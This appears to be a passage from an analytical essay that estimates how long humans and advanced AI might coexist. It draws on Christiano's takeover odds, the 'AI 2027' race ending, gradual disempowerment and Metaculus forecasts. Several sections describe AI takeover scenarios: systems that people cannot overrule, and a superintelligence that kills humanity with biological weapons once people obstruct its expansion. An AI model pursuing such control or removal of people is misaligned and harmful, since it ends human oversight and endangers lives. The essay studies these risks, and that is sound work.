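Cotra expects something near the fast end. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her view that an AI civilization could invent near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. The article calls it quite plausible that automated research would soon take AI far beyond human experts, but says almost nobody has worked out how long even a vast number of such AIs would need to build any particular technology.

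They propose choosing one technology, defining it exactly, stating how many AIs there are and what machinery they control, and then estimating the time. The only public example they know of is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labor and found that it could double in size on a scale of weeks.

A doubling time like this gives a rough value of C. Suppose machines can do without people once they control as much power as humanity uses now, about 20 terawatts, and that they start with 1 gigawatt, the output of one large power station. Their power must then grow 20,000-fold, which takes just over 14 doublings.

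| Doubling time | Time to reach 20 terawatts |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 13 months |
| 8 months | Nearly 10 years |
| 1 year | 14 years |
| 3 years | 43 years |

The 10-year and 40-year cases therefore correspond to doubling times that differ by less than a factor of five. Nobody can yet rule out either case. The 20-terawatt threshold is a guess. Binder's figure assumes that robots are already plentiful, so it excludes the years needed to build the first few million.

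Epoch AI defends this kind of analysis by citing past successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. But no one could have used his equation to predict that this would happen in 1944. Similarly, engineering studies are better at showing that machines could quickly replace a civilization's industry than at showing that they will.

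### Ways for coexistence to end

Mowshowitz points out that people who argue about AI timelines are often timing different events. He separates, among others, the year AI gains some ability, the year human decisions stop affecting the outcome, the year AI is visibly in charge, and the year everyone is dead. Centuries could pass between the last two, or the last might never come. The period of coexistence, C, can continue until everyone is dead, even if people no longer run things.

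| Ending | What happens | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Machines make the important decisions and people cannot overrule them | C continues while people keep a technological society |
| Extinction | The makers die out | C ends |
| Merger | People replace parts of themselves with machinery or become software | C ends when no biological society remains |
| Voluntary retirement | People choose to give up technology or to have too few children | C ends, probably slowly |

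Merger, the route Schneider emphasizes, is the hardest of these routes to put a date on. If the population is otherwise stable and a tenth of the remaining biological people convert each decade, half of humanity is still biological after 66 years, and 1% after 437 years. That 1% would be 80 million people, more than enough for a technological civilization, so C would continue long after most people had become machines.

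Few forecasters expect humans to start becoming non-biological soon after AGI. Metaculus users give a 4.5% chance that anyone will upload a human mind to a computer within five years of AGI. Brain implants could spread sooner, but a person with one would still be mostly biological.

Voluntary retirement would also be slow if it came through low birth rates. If women had about one child each, every generation would be roughly half the size of the last, and the population would take some 300 years to fall from 8 billion to 8 million. A vote to let machines govern would be much quicker, but it would be a loss of control by consent, and C would continue.

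### The case for a rapid takeover

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, warned of an AI takeover in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals are in control, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

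In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that, without such precautions, the arrival of superintelligence would be followed by a takeover within the same year in more than three out of ten cases.

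He argues that an explosion in AI ability would at some point outrun people's ability to control the systems, and that slowing down at that moment would be very hard. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. If a company paused to work on the problem, thieves might steal its models and continue without it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks fixing the companies' security would take months, possibly up to a year, and wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until then.

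Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he is well placed to know how the companies work, though he was speaking for himself. His percentages are personal judgments, and he admits that few people share his view that companies should stop. The percentages are also partly warnings, and if governments or companies act on them, the even odds he gave no longer apply, although he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high.

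A takeover would not determine the length of C. Christiano considers it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast that everyone would die. He also says that a takeover would end human self-determination even if people survived.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a very short window in one of its two endings. In this "race" ending, superintelligence exists by the end of 2027 and kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030, once people have become an obstacle to its expansion, so C is about three years. By 2030 the machines have built an economy of robots and factories that lets them continue without humans.

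### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until people cannot get it back. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power even where laws give them little.

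As AI takes over work, institutions need people less. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that does not, and a government that gets its revenue from automated industry has less reason to listen to voters. Each change can be legal and popular at the time. The changes reinforce one another, since rich owners of AI can influence the laws that might have restrained them, and AI-made media can influence what voters want. This process requires neither a hostile AI nor a sudden leap in ability.

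Forecasters expect at least the first step, a fall in employment. On Metaculus, the median forecast is that 39.7% of the relevant US population will have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% now. Only 28 people answered, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 17.7% to 55.6%. Lower employment also wouldn't prove that people had lost political power, since retired people in rich countries have plenty of it. But those countries still depend on other people's labor, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about states that don't need human labor at all.

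*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, notes that they combine uninterrupted technological progress with a slow loss of human power. That combination may not last long. Millions of people who have lost their jobs might force a government to restrict AI, or a capable enough system might take over abruptly. Gradual disempowerment could then be an early stage of some other outcome.

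If the decline in human influence did continue smoothly, C would probably be long. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, even though people might live through it for centuries with electricity, medicine and telescopes. Those people would still be a technological civilization in the sense C requires, although someone could reasonably object that a society kept alive by machines it neither controls nor understands is not really technological. On that stricter view, C would end at some unmarked point during the decline.

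### The case for lasting control or partnership

Machines have outperformed people at particular tasks for centuries without replacing them, because people designed the machines to serve human needs. If developers can build a superintelligence whose goals match those of its makers, its greater ability alone would not cause the makers to disappear. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, developers stop in time to build a system that remains under human control, and humanity survives alongside it. Governments could also agree to hold AI at about the level of top human experts until researchers know how to control stronger systems.

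Machines that people did not control might still let people live. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, roughly one part in 20 trillion of the sun's output. A civilization that collected even a small fraction of that output could support its makers with a tiny share of its resources, so it would need to care about them only a little. Supporting them would take a much larger share while the machines were confined to Earth and wanted the same land and energy, and people would also be easiest to remove during those first decades. A short takeoff followed by slow expansion into space would therefore be the worst combination for people.

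Keeping control of AI for a long time is harder than surviving. For people to have an even chance of keeping control for 1,000 years, the risk of losing it must average no more than 0.07% a year. For a million years, it must average no more than 0.00007%. A steady risk of 0.1% a year would be too high for either. A risk that starts high but falls quickly could be low enough, for example if early AI helps people learn to build trustworthy successors. A prediction of lasting partnership is easier to defend if it does not require people to have the final say forever.

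### What forecasters expect for the human population

On Metaculus, 41 people have forecast the biological human population five years after AGI. Their median is 8.79 billion, with half of the probability between 8.4 and 9.28 billion. In an earlier reading of the question, *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (Metaculus, 2024), 38 forecasters together gave a 1% chance that it would be below 5 billion. United Nations projections, which don't account for AGI, put the population at just under 9 billion in the mid-2030s. The Metaculus forecasters apparently expect AGI to have little effect on the population within five years.

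The forecast is weak evidence against extinction, however, because Metaculus presented the series as being about a world in which humans are not extinct. On a separate question about whether humans will go extinct, 168 forecasters put the chance at 1%. But forecasters who care about their scores have a reason to give a low number whatever they believe, because someone who says 30% loses points if humanity survives and cannot gain any if it goes extinct.

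Forecasts over longer periods also give fairly low probabilities. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Both groups answered before the rapid progress of the following years. Christiano is much more worried, but his figures are for AI takeover, so someone could accept his roughly even odds and still expect billions of people to be alive in 2035.

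If AGI came in 2030, the 10-year case would require humanity's technological civilization to end by 2040. The Metaculus population forecast does not support this, but it covers only the first half of those ten years. It also cannot be used to tell whether C is 40 years, 70 years or a million years, which matters more to the post-biological thesis.

### A machine majority with people still alive

With coexistence, a civilization's history contains T + C years of biological life and M years of artificial life, and the two overlap. Counting each kind's years separately gives:

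biological share = (T + C) ÷ (T + C + M)

If T is 135 years and the machines last a million years, the biological share is about 0.015% when C is 10 years, 0.02% when C is 70 years, and 1% when C is 10,000 years. The share becomes large only if the makers last nearly as long as their machines. If C is also a million years, the biological share is just over half, so by this count there is no artificial majority.

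Counting minds can give the opposite answer for the same history. If 9 billion people live on Earth throughout that million years, alongside an average of 10 trillion machine minds, then 99.9% of minds are artificial. Minds can therefore become mostly artificial without machines replacing any people.

Artificial minds could outnumber humans well within a 40-year window. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people, what will be* (2024) gives a median forecast of about 375,000 digital people, assuming there are any. That population would have to double 14.5 times to outnumber humanity, which would happen about 20 years after AGI if it doubled every year. The estimate is extremely uncertain. Only 35 people took part, the middle half of their forecast runs from 659 digital people to 377 million, and they gave a 3.2% chance of more than 10 quadrillion. Digital people are also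 only one kind of artificial mind, so artificial minds could become the majority sooner if other AI systems were counted.

Long coexistence affects the versions of the thesis differently. Dick's claim can be true while the makers survive, if the machine population is large enough. Shostak's calculation depends on when the makers lose control, not on when they disappear. If machines took control three years after AGI and people lived on for a million years, an astronomer who detected that civilization would almost certainly find it run by machines, with their makers still alive.
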